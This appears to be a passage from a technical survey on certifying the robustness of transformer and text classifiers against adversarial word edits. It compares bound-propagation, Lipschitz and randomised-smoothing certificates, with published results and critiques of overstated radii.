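Shi, Zhang and colleagues applied this to small sentiment classifiers in *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (2020). The classifiers had one to three layers, four attention heads (parallel attention operations) per layer and 256 numbers per word. They let the embedding of one word move in any direction and computed the largest distance at which the label provably stays the same. For comparison, they tried every word in the vocabulary at that position and recorded the distance to the nearest one that changes the label, which is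 an upper limit on the true safe distance.

| Data and layers | Interval bounds | Linear relaxation | Nearest harmful word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, 1 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.483 | 1.005 |
| Yelp, 2 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.149 | 1.103 |
| Yelp, 3 | 7.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.072 | 1.090 |
| SST, 1 | 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.454 | 0.658 |
| SST, 2 | 3.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.315 | 0.628 |
| SST, 3 | 6.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.173 | 0.590 |

*Average distances over word positions and ten test sentences, from Shi and colleagues. Yelp is a collection of business reviews and SST a collection of sentences from film reviews.*

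With interval bounds, each additional layer makes the certified radius several hundred to a thousand times smaller. The linear relaxation does far better but also gets worse with depth. On Yelp, its certified radius falls from 48% of the distance to the nearest harmful word with one layer to 7% with three. The deeper networks are no easier to fool, judged by that distance, so the decline seems to come mostly from the proof method. The networks had no special training for certification, which puts interval bounds at a disadvantage in this comparison.

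Tracking linear functions through a transformer takes a lot of computation, because after one attention layer every position depends on every other. Shi and colleagues computed the bounds for attention layers forwards, as functions of the altered words only, and the bounds for other layers backwards. On Yelp, for networks a quarter as wide as those in the table, this reduced the average time from about 140 seconds to about 25, with almost no loss of tightness. They also removed the division by the standard deviation from layer normalisation, a rescaling step, because the division loosened the bounds. They left out BERT because the methods of the time could not verify it tightly.

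The radii can also serve as an explanation, since a small radius suggests that the prediction is sensitive to that word. Shi and colleagues tested this on 100 SST sentences with a one-layer network, using human ratings of each word's distance from neutral, from 0 to 2. The words with the smallest certified radii, relative to the size of their embeddings, had an average rating of 0.57, and those with the largest had 0.01. When words were chosen by gradient instead, the corresponding averages were 0.47 and 0.40. The certificates therefore separated emotional words from neutral ones more clearly, but the ratings don't measure which words the network used.

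### Zonotopes

A zonotope describes a set of points by a centre and a list of shared error terms. A number between 0 and 1 is written as 0.5 + 0.5e, where e can be anything from −1 to 1. Any other number that depends on the same uncertainty contains the same e, so the terms cancel in x − x. *Fast and precise certification of transformers* (Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2021) used zonotopes in a verifier called DeepT.

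Bonaert and colleagues point out that zonotopes can be added, subtracted and scaled exactly. For products and curved functions such as the exponential, the verifier uses a linear approximation and adds a new error term large enough to cover the difference, which makes the result looser. *Cert-RNN*, a verifier for recurrent networks, does the same and searches for the approximation that gives the tightest result. Each approximation increases the number of error terms and therefore the amount of computation.

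An ordinary zonotope starts from a box, in which each coordinate varies independently. DeepT uses an extended form that can also start from a ball, in which a large movement in one coordinate leaves less room for the others. Bonaert and colleagues report average certified radii 28 times larger than those of earlier methods. They also certified transformers on long sequences against attacks that could replace any word with any of its synonyms. Checking every variant of the certified sequences would have taken 100 to 1,000 times as long as certifying them.

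### Exact bounds for the softmax

Instead of approximating the softmax, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, compute its exact worst case. Their problem starts once a verifier has found a range for each attention score and a lower bound c_j for each word's value. They want the lowest possible weighted average

Σ c_j exp(s_j) / Σ exp(s_j),

with each score s_j anywhere in its range. If all scores but one stay fixed, the average moves in only one direction as the remaining score rises. The lowest average therefore occurs with every score at one end of its range. For K words this leaves 2ᴷ combinations, but most of them cannot be the minimum. Words with values below the minimum average should have as much weight as possible, and words above it as little as possible. After sorting the words by value, the program only has to try the K + 1 places where the switch could occur.

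In the example where both values are 1, this method returns exactly 1. For "great film" it returns the same 0.464 as before, because it treats scores and values as unrelated. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi prove that no sound method can give a tighter bound from these ranges and value bounds alone. Tightening it requires information about how scores and values vary together.

The tests used small image classifiers, not text. One classifier distinguished handwritten zeros from ones by splitting each picture into 16 tiles, which it treated like words. When every pixel could change by up to 0.03, the certified share of correctly classified pictures rose from 20.3% with standard linear relaxation to 77.8% with the new method. For all ten digits, it rose only from 0.1% to 1.2%. For a more realistic block with further layers after the attention, tested on pictures of clothing at a limit of 0.02,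 certified accuracy rose from 5.6% to 14.0%. All these networks had only one block. The theorem also assumes exact arithmetic, while the reported certificates use ordinary computer arithmetic.

### Is a weak certificate the method's fault?

Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, tries to distinguish loose certification methods from fragile networks for a single attention head. Finding the worst case is NP-hard when the query and a key both vary inside boxes, even with only two tokens, and the softmax is not the source of the difficulty. Once the score between the two tokens can vary by a moderate amount, no efficient method can guarantee an answer within 1/200 of the output's full range on every such head, unless P = NP. These are worst-case results, so many ordinary heads may be easier.

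The problem becomes easy if the verifier uses the list of substitutes instead of a box around them. For "great film", the weighted average can only fall below 0.5 if

Σ exp(s_j) × (v_j − 0.5)

can fall below zero, where v_j is the value of word j. Each word has its own term in this sum, so the verifier can choose the worst substitute for each word separately. The worst first word is "good", with 4.95 × 0.8 = 3.96, and the worst second word is "movie", with 0.82 × (−0.9) = −0.74. The total is positive, so every variant keeps its label. Repeating the test with other thresholds finds the exact minimum. In a real head the scores also depend on the query, so the program repeats the search for each substitute of the query word. That is still far less work than trying all combinations.

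This doesn't extend to a second layer. After one layer of attention, the vector at each position depends on all the words. The list of possible vectors may then be as long as the list of variants, so the verifier has to return to boxes or something similar.

For convex sets such as balls, Ataei builds a certificate that treats scores and values jointly. Halving the perturbation radius cuts the certificate's error to about a quarter, but only halves the error of interval bounds. The certificate was tighter than CROWN (the linear relaxation that Shi and colleagues extended to transformers) on every head of GPT-2 small, typically by a factor of four to twenty.

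GPT-2 small, with 12 blocks of 12 heads and about 124 million parameters, is the largest transformer in these experiments whose size is clear. But Ataei certified each head separately, for changes to its input vectors, and did not certify the model's answer to an altered text. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) still describes transformer verification as "at a very early stage".

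### Lipschitz certificates

All the methods so far use a fixed number of positions, so they don't directly cover inserted or deleted letters. Interval bounds also have trouble with substitutions of any letter for any other, because if every position could change, the box would contain every text of that length.

A Lipschitz certificate covers these edits by limiting how fast the output can change. A function has Lipschitz constant K if moving the input by some distance never moves the output by more than K times that distance. Suppose the right class leads by 2.5 points and a single edit can reduce the lead by at most 1 point. After two edits the lead is still at least 0.5, so the certified radius is 2. In general,

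certified radius = lead / (largest change per edit), rounded down,

taking the smallest result over all the wrong classes. One ordinary run of the network is enough to find the lead, and the largest change per edit can be computed in advance.

The usual estimate of this constant is the product of the layers' constants, as Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) explain in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*. The product is a valid upper limit, but it is often too high because the change that one layer amplifies most may not be the one that the next layer amplifies most. Overestimates of the individual constants also multiply. Earlier work gave a constant of 1 for the softmax, while Luo and colleagues show that it is 1/2. Ten such overestimates would make the limit 1,024 times too high.

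Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, developed the first such certificate for edit distance, called LipsLev. It covers convolutional networks that read a text letter by letter. The proof follows one edit through the network:

- A substitution moves the embedded text by the distance between two letters' vectors, and an insertion or deletion by the length of one letter's vector. M(E) is the largest of all these amounts.
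- A convolutional layer applies the same filter to every run of q neighbouring positions. Each vector therefore enters q calculations, with weight matrices K₁ to K_q, and the layer multiplies the total movement by at most M(K) = ‖K₁‖ + … + ‖K_q‖.
- The network adds up the results over all positions and computes the class scores from the total. The lead of one class over another changes by at most the length of the difference between their weight vectors.

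The largest change per edit is the product of these limits. To compare sequences of different lengths inside the network, the researchers use a version of edit distance in which the weight of each step depends on the vectors involved. They also divide each layer by its limit during training, so that one edit cannot change the lead by more than 1.

They tested classifiers with a single convolutional layer on AG-News, a collection of news items sorted by topic. A single edit can turn an item into any of up to 85,686 different texts. The best classifier classified 74.80% of unedited items correctly.

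| Method | One edit | Two edits | Seconds per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack (upper bound) | 62.20 | 46.47 | 7.32 |
| Checking every variant (exact) | 62.07 | too slow | 29.12 |
| Interval bounds (lower bound) | 29.10 | not supported | 31.54 |
| LipsLev (lower bound) | 38.80 | 13.93 | 0.0097 |

*Accuracy on AG-News in per cent, from Abad Rocamora and colleagues.*

For one edit the true robust accuracy is known, and LipsLev proves a little over three fifths of it. For two edits the true robust accuracy is between 13.93% and 46.47%. The interval method is as slow as checking every variant, because it must run the convolutional layer on each one before it can compute a box, so there is no reason to use it for one edit. However, it proved more than LipsLev on two of the other data sets. On IMDB film reviews the best results for one edit were 61.50% and 31.37%.

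LipsLev's speed comes at the expense of accuracy. On SST, with validation data, an ordinarily trained network had a clean accuracy of 87.2%, but under the bound a single edit could change the lead by up to 129 points, and LipsLev certified nothing. With the limit built in, clean accuracy fell to 66.6% and certified accuracy rose to only 7.2%. Abad Rocamora and colleagues also tried a penalty on the constant. With a strong penalty, one network had a clean accuracy of 56.2% and a certified accuracy of 55.7%. A classifier that always gives the same answer would also have a certified accuracy of 55.7%, because no edit can change its output.

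LipsLev does not cover transformers. A standard transformer has no finite Lipschitz constant, because attention multiplies quantities that both depend on the input. The simplest example of such a product is x², whose slope, 2x, has no upper limit. Researchers have modified image transformers to have a finite constant, or computed one that holds only near a given input, but extending these methods to edit distance is not straightforward. The tokenizer is another obstacle, because the proof would need a limit on how many tokens one edited letter can change.

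### What blocks these proofs for large language models

Large language models have dozens of layers, and each layer loosens the bounds. In the Yelp classifiers of Shi and colleagues, the second layer reduced the certified radius to about a third, and the third layer halved it. If each further layer also halved it, 40 more layers would make it about a trillion times smaller. Ataei shows that methods that bound one operation at a time cannot avoid part of this loss, because they add up worst cases that no single input produces together.

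Tighter methods require more computation. If a model has 4,096 numbers per embedding and one word can change, a linear relaxation that expresses its bounds in terms of that word needs 8,192 coefficients for each number that an ordinary run computes. Branch and bound splits the perturbation set into smaller pieces and bounds each one separately. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi measured 268 to 395 seconds per example for this method on selected small attention blocks, some with only four tokens. Interval bounds are fast enough to compute for a large model, but they are the loosest.

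All these proofs also require the model's weights. If a model is available only through an online service, its developer could compute a certificate but a customer could not, and an outside auditor would need access to the weights to check it.

The remaining obstacle is training. The strongest results for interval bounds and LipsLev come from networks trained to be easy to certify, and these networks lost accuracy. Doing the same for a large language model would mean repeating at least part of its training with a bound in the objective, and the bound would have to be tight enough across all the layers to be useful for training. According to Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, guarantees for models of this size mostly concern things like a filter around the model, its behaviour over a distribution of prompts, or rules that a monitor enforces while it runs, rather than the network's internal computation.

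## Certificates from averaging over random edits

Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee without bounding the values inside the network. A program makes many randomly edited copies of a text, runs a model on each copy and returns the most common label. The proof uses only how often the model outputs each label, so the model can have any size or design, and customers of an online service can use the method without access to the weights.

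The original model f is the base classifier, and the program built around it is the smoothed classifier g:

p_c(x) = the probability that f labels a randomly edited copy of x as c,

g(x) = the class c with the largest p_c(x).

The probability p_c(x) is the vote for class c. The certificate applies to g, not f, so a single edit may still change the answer when f is run directly on the text. Anyone who wants the guarantee has to deploy g, which means running f many times for every prediction.

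### The masking certificate

Suppose each copy shows k of the text's L words, chosen at random, and hides the rest behind a blank marker. An attacker replaces r words with any others. If all r of them are hidden in a copy, the copy looks the same whether it came from the original text or the altered one, so f gives it the same label. There are C(L,k) ways to choose the k visible words, and C(L−r,k) of them avoid the replaced words. The attacker can therefore affect only this share of the copies:

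Δ = 1 − C(L−r,k) / C(L,k).

In the worst case, every affected copy voted for the right label before the change and votes against it afterwards. The right label's share of the vote falls by at most Δ, so if it starts above 0.5 + Δ, it stays above half and the label still wins.

For a 100-word text with 10 visible words and two classes, the numbers are as follows.

| Words replaced | Copies the attacker cannot affect | Vote needed |
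|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 0.600 |
| 2 | 80.9% | 0.691 |
| 3 | 72.7% | 0.773 |
| 4 | 65.2% | 0.848 |
| 5 | 58.4% | 0.916 |
| 6 | 52.2% | 0.978 |
| 7 | 46.7% | none is enough |

An attacker who changes seven words can affect more than half of the copies, so even a unanimous vote cannot be certified. The largest certifiable radius depends on the masking rate, not on the quality of the base classifier. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, a radius of 6 covers about 10³⁷ texts.

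### Estimating the vote

A 100-word text has 17 trillion different copies with 10 visible words, so the program estimates the vote from a random sample. If 1,000 sampled copies all receive the same label, the vote is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence, by the same calculation as for the 688 random variants in the first section. That is enough to certify six replaced words. If 10 of the 1,000 copies disagree, the lower bound drops to about 0.976, enough for only five. The standard formula for such bounds is the Clopper–Pearson interval. Programs usually draw one batch of copies to pick the label and a second to bound its vote, so the choice of label does not bias the count.

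The confidence level applies to each input separately. Most of the text experiments below use 95%, which allows false certificates for up to 5% of inputs on average.

Sampling causes a second error when the program is used. The certificate applies to the exact vote, but the program has to estimate the vote again for every text it receives. In the example, a text with six replaced words is only guaranteed a vote above 0.993 − 0.478 = 0.515. With a vote that close to one half, a majority of 1,000 new copies will pick the wrong label about 16% of the time, and it takes about 10,000 copies to reduce this to 0.1%. The copies must also be unpredictable, because an attacker who knew in advance which words each copy would show could choose replacements to suit that sample.

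### Published results for masking

In *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]* (2023), Zeng, Xu and colleagues adapted this proof from a method that hides random pixels in images. Their method, RanMASK, trains RoBERTa on masked texts as the base classifier. They drew 1,000 masked copies to choose each label and 5,000 to certify it. With 90% of the words masked, they reported certifying more than half of the AG-News items against any change of five words, with 91.1% accuracy on unaltered items. On SST, they could at best certify more than half of the sentences against any change of two words.

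These radii appear to be one word too large. If a program masks only 20% of the words, each word is visible in about 80% of the copies, so no vote can certify even one replacement. Yet the paper's results for SST give a median radius of 1 at that rate. The printed algorithm may explain this, because it raises the number of replaced words until the test fails and then returns the number that failed. For *CERT-ED*, Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024) reran RanMASK on AG-News with 80%, 90% and 95% of the words masked and found median radii of 2, 4 and 4, where Zeng and colleagues had reported 3, 5 and 5. *MaskPure* (2024), which follows a similar procedure, reports a radius of 1 with only 10% of the words masked, which is impossible for the same reason.

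RanMASK also departs from the worst case. Zeng and colleagues multiply Δ by β, the share of affected copies that voted for the right label before the change. This is valid because changing a copy that already had the wrong label cannot take a vote away from the right one. However, β depends on which words the attacker replaces, and they substitute the right label's share of the vote across all copies. They found the two numbers very close when the replaced positions are random, but an attacker doesn't choose positions at random.

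For the 100-word text with a vote of 0.9, the test computes 0.9 − 0.9 × 0.416 = 0.525 for five replaced words and issues a certificate. But suppose every copy with the wrong label hides all five of the most informative words. Then every copy that shows at least one of those words votes for the right label, so β is 1. An attacker who replaces the five words may flip all these votes, which lowers the vote to 0.9 − 0.416 = 0.484 and changes the label. The worst-case formula certifies only four replaced words here.

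Neither problem affects the basic masking proof, and researchers still use it. *RobustMask* (2025) extends it to models that rank texts.

### Sampling synonyms

A narrower perturbation set allows a different proof. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) considers an attacker who may replace every word at once, but only with synonyms from a known table. The method makes each random copy of the input by replacing every word with a random member of its neighbour set, which contains up to 100 similar words.

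Suppose the attacker changes "great" to "superb". If the neighbour sets of the two words have 95 of 100 members in common, the random draw for that position can be the same in 95% of cases. Over several positions the overlaps multiply, so

change in any vote ≤ 1 − q₁ × q₂ × … × q_r,

where qᵢ is the smallest overlap between the neighbour set of word i and that of any of its synonyms. If the attacker may change only some of the words, the formula uses those with the smallest overlaps. The right class must lead the runner-up by more than twice this amount, since one vote can fall while the other rises. Ye and colleagues prove that no better bound exists for a method that knows only these two votes.

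For a 215-word review in which every word may change, the product must exceed one half, so the overlaps must average at least 99.7%. Overlaps this high are possible because the method links words through chains of synonyms and gives every word in a linked group the same neighbour set if the group has fewer than 100 words. The overlap within such a group is exactly 1, so swapping one of its words for another does not change the smoothed classifier's output. Only words in larger groups can lower the product.

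On IMDB, Ye and colleagues used smoothing to certify 81.16% of reviews with a convolutional network, compared with 79.74% for the interval bounds of Jia and colleagues under the same synonym table. With BERT, which was too large for the interval method, they certified 87.35%. An ordinary BERT model scored 91% on unaltered reviews and 20.1% under attack. On a harder task with Amazon reviews, smoothing certified only 24.92%, and interval bounds certified 14.00%.

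Larger neighbour sets bring certified accuracy closer to clean accuracy, but they also blur distinctions that the classifier needs. With up to 20 words per set, the convolutional network had a clean accuracy of 88.47% and a certified accuracy of 65.58%. With up to 1,000 words, the figures were 67.54% and 65.13%. Certified accuracy was highest with sets of up to 100 words.

The certificate doesn't apply if the attacker uses a misspelling or a synonym missing from the table. Zeng and colleagues developed RanMASK to cover these cases, and its proof allows any replacement.

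### Random deletion

Neither proof covers inserted or deleted words. A masked copy has the same length as its source, so after an insertion no copy of the new text can be identical to a copy of the old one.

Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023), in *RS-Del*, solve this by deleting words instead of masking them. Each word disappears with probability p, independently of the others, and the remaining words close up. This covers insertions and replacements as well as deletions, although the random edits are all deletions. The proof compares both texts with their longest common subsequence, the longest series of words that they share in the same order:

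- If the attacker replaces r words, the shared series consists of all the other words. The r differing words disappear from a copy of either text with probability pʳ. What remains is then a random copy of the shared series, so f votes in the same way for both texts. The vote falls by at most 1 − pʳ.
- If the attacker inserts r words, the shared series is the original text itself. The inserted words disappear with probability pʳ, so the new vote is at least pʳ times the old one.
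- If the attacker deletes r words, a similar argument applies with the two texts exchanged.

With p = 0.9 and a vote of 0.9, one replacement can lower the vote to 0.80 and one insertion to 0.81. Replacements are the worst case, so a single formula covers any mixture of r edits. For two classes, with μ as the lower bound on the vote, the certified radius is

r = log(1.5 − μ) / log p, rounded down.

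At p = 0.9, a unanimous vote gives a radius of 6, the same maximum as in the masking example, but for a larger set of perturbations.

Huang and colleagues tested RS-Del on computer programs instead of text, using a network that reads a file byte by byte and classifies it as malicious or benign.

| Bytes deleted | Clean accuracy | Median certified radius | Highest possible radius |
|---|---|---|---|
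| none | 98.9% | – | – |
| 90% | 97.1% | 6 | 6 |
| 95% | 97.8% | 13 | 13 |
| 97% | 97.4% | 22 | 22 |
| 99% | 98.1% | 68 | 68 |
| 99.5% | 96.5% | 137 | 138 |
| 99.9% | 83.7% | 688 | 692 |

*Radii in bytes, on the Sleipnir2 collection of files, from Huang and colleagues. The last column is the formula's value for a unanimous vote.*

The median radius is at or near the ceiling in every row, so the deletion rate almost entirely determines it. For 91% of the files, the classifier was correct and had a certificate covering 128 edited bytes. The median radius of 137 bytes is only 0.06% of the file size. Lowering the share of votes needed to call a file malicious raised the median radius for malicious files to as much as 582 bytes without reducing overall accuracy. The threshold was lowered because attackers want malware to look harmless and have little reason to make harmless files look malicious.

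CERT-ED extends the proof to any number of classes and applies it to text. It certifies a prediction against r edits if the top class leads the runner-up by at least 2(1 − pʳ). If the four topics of AG-News receive votes of 0.46, 0.18, 0.18 and 0.18, no class has a majority, so a rule that requires more than half of the votes certifies nothing. The lead of 0.28 still exceeds the 0.2 that CERT-ED requires for one edit at p = 0.9.

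| Data | Average words | No smoothing | RanMASK | CERT-ED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News, news topics (80%) | 38 | 94.84 | 93.91 / 2 | 93.33 / 2 |
| IMDB, film reviews (90%) | 231 | 93.47 | 86.87 / 2 | 88.26 / 2 |
| Spam-assassin, spam (90%) | 228 | 98.02 | 97.65 / 6 | 97.81 / 6 |
| LUN, unreliable news (90%) | 270 | 99.16 | 97.91 / 6 | 98.28 / 6 |
| SatNews, satirical news (95%) | 385 | 94.22 | 90.10 / 7 | 92.07 / 8 |

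*Clean accuracy in per cent / median certified radius in words, from Huang and colleagues. The rate in brackets is the share of words masked or deleted.*

The base classifier was RoBERTa, run on 1,000 copies of each text to choose the label and 4,000 to compute the certificate. At a rate of 90%, the certified radius reaches its ceiling of 6 for spam and unreliable news, but only 2 for film reviews. Many of the words in a message usually indicate whether it is spam, while the sentiment of a review may depend on a few. Where CERT-ED and RanMASK have equal radii, CERT-ED still covers more texts because it includes insertions and deletions. On IMDB, its set is at least three times as large as RanMASK's.

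The attack results were more mixed. CERT-ED had a higher attack accuracy than RanMASK against all the attacks that replace words or characters. Against an attack that inserts words, its attack accuracy on IMDB reviews was only 71.1%, compared with 81.9% for RanMASK, although only CERT-ED has a proof that covers insertions. Huang and colleagues suggest that the attacker could make more attempts against CERT-ED in the ten minutes allowed for each attack, because CERT-ED's shorter copies make it run about three times faster.

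*AdaptDel* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2025), from the same group, replaces the fixed deletion rate with one that depends on properties of the input, such as its length, and reports gains of up to 30 orders of magnitude in the size of the certified set. In the CERT-ED experiments, each additional edit enlarged the set by six or seven orders of magnitude, so a gain of 30 orders corresponds to four or five more edits.

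### Four kinds of noise

*Text-CRS* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2023) uses a different kind of noise for each of four word operations. For synonym substitution, it uses a staircase-shaped distribution that makes close synonyms more likely than distant ones. For reordering, it shuffles word positions uniformly. For insertion, it adds Gaussian (bell-curve) noise to the embeddings, and for deletion, it sets random embeddings to zero. It describes every operation as a rearrangement of positions combined with a change to the embeddings, and certifies both.

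Noise on embeddings brings in theorems from image recognition. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the label stays the same for every change to the embeddings of length up to

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where p_A and p_B are the two highest votes, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. Votes of 0.99 and 0.01 give R = 2.33σ. This is a distance in embedding space, and a further step has to translate it into a number of words.

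Text-CRS reports an average certified accuracy of 81.7% against five representative attacks, using an LSTM and BERT on AG-News, Amazon and IMDB. It also reports higher certified accuracy against synonym substitution than earlier methods, including SAFER. CERT-ED argues that Text-CRS covers only some of the texts within a given edit distance, and that as an edit-distance certificate it is vacuous for any text longer than two words. Both claims can be true, because a proof for particular operations may cover many attacks and still miss some texts that are one arbitrary edit away from the original.

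### When the noise or the sample depends on the text

The proofs compare the votes for two texts under known noise. If the deletion rate depends on the text, an attacker's edit may also change the rate, and the formula above no longer applies. AdaptDel therefore had to extend the theory to variable rates before it could issue certificates.

*CluCERT* shows how later steps can break the masking proof. It first has a language model shorten the text to its most important words, and the radius applies to this shortened text. It then replaces randomly chosen words with synonyms, sorts the copies into clusters by meaning, and counts only the votes of the largest cluster. It certifies GPT-3.5 and reports average radii of 3.51 words on AG-News and 1.58 on SST, compared with 2.78 and 1.24 for RanMASK.

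The first problem is that CluCERT uses the masking formula but replaces hidden words with synonyms. The masking proof requires that a copy carry no information about a hidden word. If an attacker changes "thoughtful" to "polite", copies of the new text contain synonyms of "polite" even where "polite" itself is absent. The copies of the two texts are then no longer identical, so Δ does not limit the change in the vote. SAFER's proof accounts for this difference through the overlap between neighbour sets.

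The clustering causes two more problems. Δ is a share of all copies, but the program applies it to only the copies that remain after filtering. In the 100-word example, three replaced words affect 27% of the copies. If the filter keeps half of all copies, the affected ones could make up 55% of those that remain. Also, whether a copy remains depends on the rest of the batch, so the votes are not the independent draws from a fixed distribution that the Clopper–Pearson formula requires. CluCERT's theorem shows that a higher vote gives a larger radius if the limit on the change stays the same, but filtering can change that limit. The reported radii are therefore better read as estimates than as certificates.

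The certificate still holds after filtering if the program checks each masked copy separately and counts every rejected copy as a vote against the label. The filter is then part of the base classifier, and the proof applies to the combination.

### Radius, accuracy and cost

A larger radius requires a base classifier that can work with less text. If the classifier sees k of a text's L words, the radius is at most about 0.69 × L/k words. Certifying a 100-word text against any change to 20 of its words therefore requires a classifier that can recognise the label from three visible words.

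Files tolerate such high deletion rates because they are long. A 250,000-byte file that loses 99.5% of its bytes still has about 1,250 left. At the same rate, a 100-word review would have no words left in 61% of its copies.

It also explains where smoothing fails. With 90% of the words masked, RanMASK's accuracy on SST was 49.6%, no better than guessing between two labels. Zeng and colleagues give the example of a text whose only positive word is "love". Once that word is masked in more than half of the copies, most of the votes no longer reflect the sentiment. CERT-ED reports the same failure on IMDB reviews, where masking 95% of the words reduced RanMASK's accuracy to 50.00%, while deleting words at that rate still left accuracy at 85.58%.

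The proof holds for any base classifier, but models with ordinary training usually do badly on randomly edited text. SAFER, RanMASK, RS-Del and CERT-ED all trained their models on text edited this way. A customer who cannot retrain a model can still compute a valid certificate, but the votes may be too divided to give a useful radius.

Certifying one text takes 6,000 runs of the model with RanMASK's settings and 5,000 with CERT-ED's. At 20 milliseconds per run, 5,000 runs take 100 seconds in sequence, but they can also run in parallel. More copies bring the lower bound closer to the true vote, but they cannot raise the maximum number of edits that can be certified. In the masking example, 307 unanimous copies are enough to certify six words at 99.9% confidence, which is the most that any number of copies can certify.

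Predictions need many copies even when no certificate is required. The attack tests in RanMASK and CERT-ED used only 100 copies per prediction to save time. At that number, a text whose vote has fallen to the guaranteed minimum of 0.515 gets the wrong label about a third of the time.

Small samples can also make a classifier look more robust than it is, because random changes in its output mislead the attacker's search for harmful edits. *Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications* (2023) reports that a classifier with random masking became more vulnerable to attack as the number of masked copies used for each prediction rose from one. The researchers conclude that its apparent robustness came largely from misleading the attacker's search. Counting one vote per copy can have a similar effect. On AG-News, RanMASK's accuracy under a synonym attack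 was 55.1% when each copy cast one vote and 42.7% when the program averaged the copies' scores, which give the attacker more information about which words to change.

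## When the certified edits do not match meaning

All the certificates so far take the perturbation set as given. A certificate means that a classifier is robust in the everyday sense only if every text in the set has the same right answer as the original and the set includes the rewordings people actually use.

A four-word review shows how hard it is to meet both conditions. Replacing one word turns "The movie was good" into "the movie was bad", and inserting one word turns it into "the movie was not good". "An enjoyable thriller" has the same sentiment as the original but shares no words with it, so it is four edits away. Any edit-distance set that contains this paraphrase also contains both negative reviews, along with every other text of up to four words.

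The masking and deletion certificates in the previous section allow any word as a replacement. If a classifier calls "the movie was good" positive, a certified radius of 1 would prove that it also calls "the movie was bad" positive. Longer texts can allow a larger radius without this problem, because a single word less often determines the correct label, although detectors of harmful prompts face the same limit.

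### Synonyms that change the right answer

Synonym lists are meant to exclude such replacements, but distance between word vectors is a poor way to choose synonyms. *The King is Naked* (La Malfa and Kwiatkowska, 2021) points out that many embeddings place words close together if they occur in similar contexts, so "good" and "bad" can be neighbours. If "bad" is on the list for "good", certified training pushes the classifier to ignore the difference between them.

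Jia and colleagues therefore chose substitutes using a separate set of vectors in which antonyms are far apart. They based their lists on an earlier attack that could replace the same word repeatedly and so drift from its original meaning. To prevent this, they allowed only direct substitutes for each original word.

In their vocabulary check from the second section, chains of similar words linked 19,122 words, including "good" and "bad", which shows how far meaning could drift. The researchers rejected the idea this check tested, so it doesn't show that their certified set contains such pairs. The check also found that 24,389 words, nearly half of the vocabulary, have no neighbours, so the certificate covers no substitutions for them.

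There is less evidence that single steps preserve the label. Jia and colleagues cite human judgements that texts altered by the earlier attack kept their labels, but the certified set includes texts in which every word may have changed.

One unsuitable synonym can affect a large part of the set. In the 20-word review from the first section, with three synonyms per word, each synonym appears in a quarter of the variants, or about 275 billion texts. If a synonym reverses the sentiment, a classifier must mislabel all of those texts to receive a certificate for the review.

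Whether a substitute is suitable also depends on the task. Replacing "good" with "best" leaves a film review positive, but Casadio and colleagues note that the same swap can change whether one sentence follows from another. For example, a team can be good without being the best.

The same applies to negation, which usually reverses the label of a film review. A chatbot should still disclose what it is when asked "Can u tell me if you are not a chatbot?", so Casadio and colleagues included negation among their edits for that task. They left it out for a second classifier, which recognises medical questions, because negation would change "pain when straightening knee" to "no pain when straightening knee", and it is unclear whether that is still a medical question.

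### Human judgements of automatic edits

Casadio and colleagues asked two annotators to compare 290 altered sentences with their originals and decide whether the original's label was still correct for each altered sentence. Some alterations followed fixed rules, such as adding a typo, deleting a word or changing the tense. The others were rewordings by the language model Vicuna.

| Task and type of edit | First annotator | Second annotator |
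|---|---|---|
| Chatbot questions, rules | 88 / 1 / 11 | 85 / 5 / 10 |
| Chatbot questions, Vicuna | 78 / 20 / 2 | 70 / 24 / 6 |
| Medical questions, rules | 90 / 0 / 10 | 97.5 / 0 / 2.5 |
| Medical questions, Vicuna | 88 / 4 / 8 | 74 / 0 / 26 |

*Label still correct / incorrect / unsure, in per cent, from Casadio and colleagues.*

One annotator considered the label wrong for 10 of the 50 rewordings by the chatbot Vicuna, and the other for 12. But they often disagreed about which rewordings had kept their labels, and their agreement score was only 0.29, where 1 is perfect agreement. If two careful readers disagree about a sentence's label, it is unclear what a certificate for that sentence should prove.

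A reworded sentence can stay close in meaning to the original and still change its label. One original question was whether being able to feel emotions would "make you a computer or an actual human". Vicuna reworded this as "if a computer can feel, does that make it a machine or a person". Both annotators rated the two as similar but judged that the label had changed. The original is about the chatbot, while the rewording is about computers in general.

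The reverse also happens. Vicuna changed "How long will I be contagious?" to "How many years will I be contagious?", and added a mention of low blood sugar to a question about headaches from not eating enough. Both are still medical questions, so a certificate that covers them is correct for this classifier, but it would not be correct for a program that had to answer them.

### Regions with few sentences in them

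Casadio and colleagues certify regions of embedding space instead of lists of words. A pretrained model turns each question into a vector, and a small classifier labels the vector. The verifier covers only the classifier, so the proof depends on the embedding model placing similar questions close together. Casadio and colleagues use the term "embedding gap" for the mismatch between a region of vectors and the sentences it is supposed to represent.

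The gap can also make a proof harder to find, as with the boxes in interval bound propagation. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska point out that a region cannot grow past a vector that the classifier mislabels, even if no word has that vector.

Casadio and colleagues estimated how many unseen sentences their regions contain by generating altered versions of the positive questions, those that call for disclosure or ask about medicine. They call the share of these versions that fall inside at least one region "generalisability", and the share of regions with a proof "verifiability". The table compares four kinds of region, using classifiers with ordinary training and the verifier ERAN.

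| Region | Chatbot questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Small cube around each question | 88.67 / 1.95 | 97.86 / 0.09 |
| Cube ten times as wide | 0.00 / 38.47 | 5.00 / 28.49 |
| One box for all positive questions | 0.00 / 50.91 | 0.00 / 37.13 |
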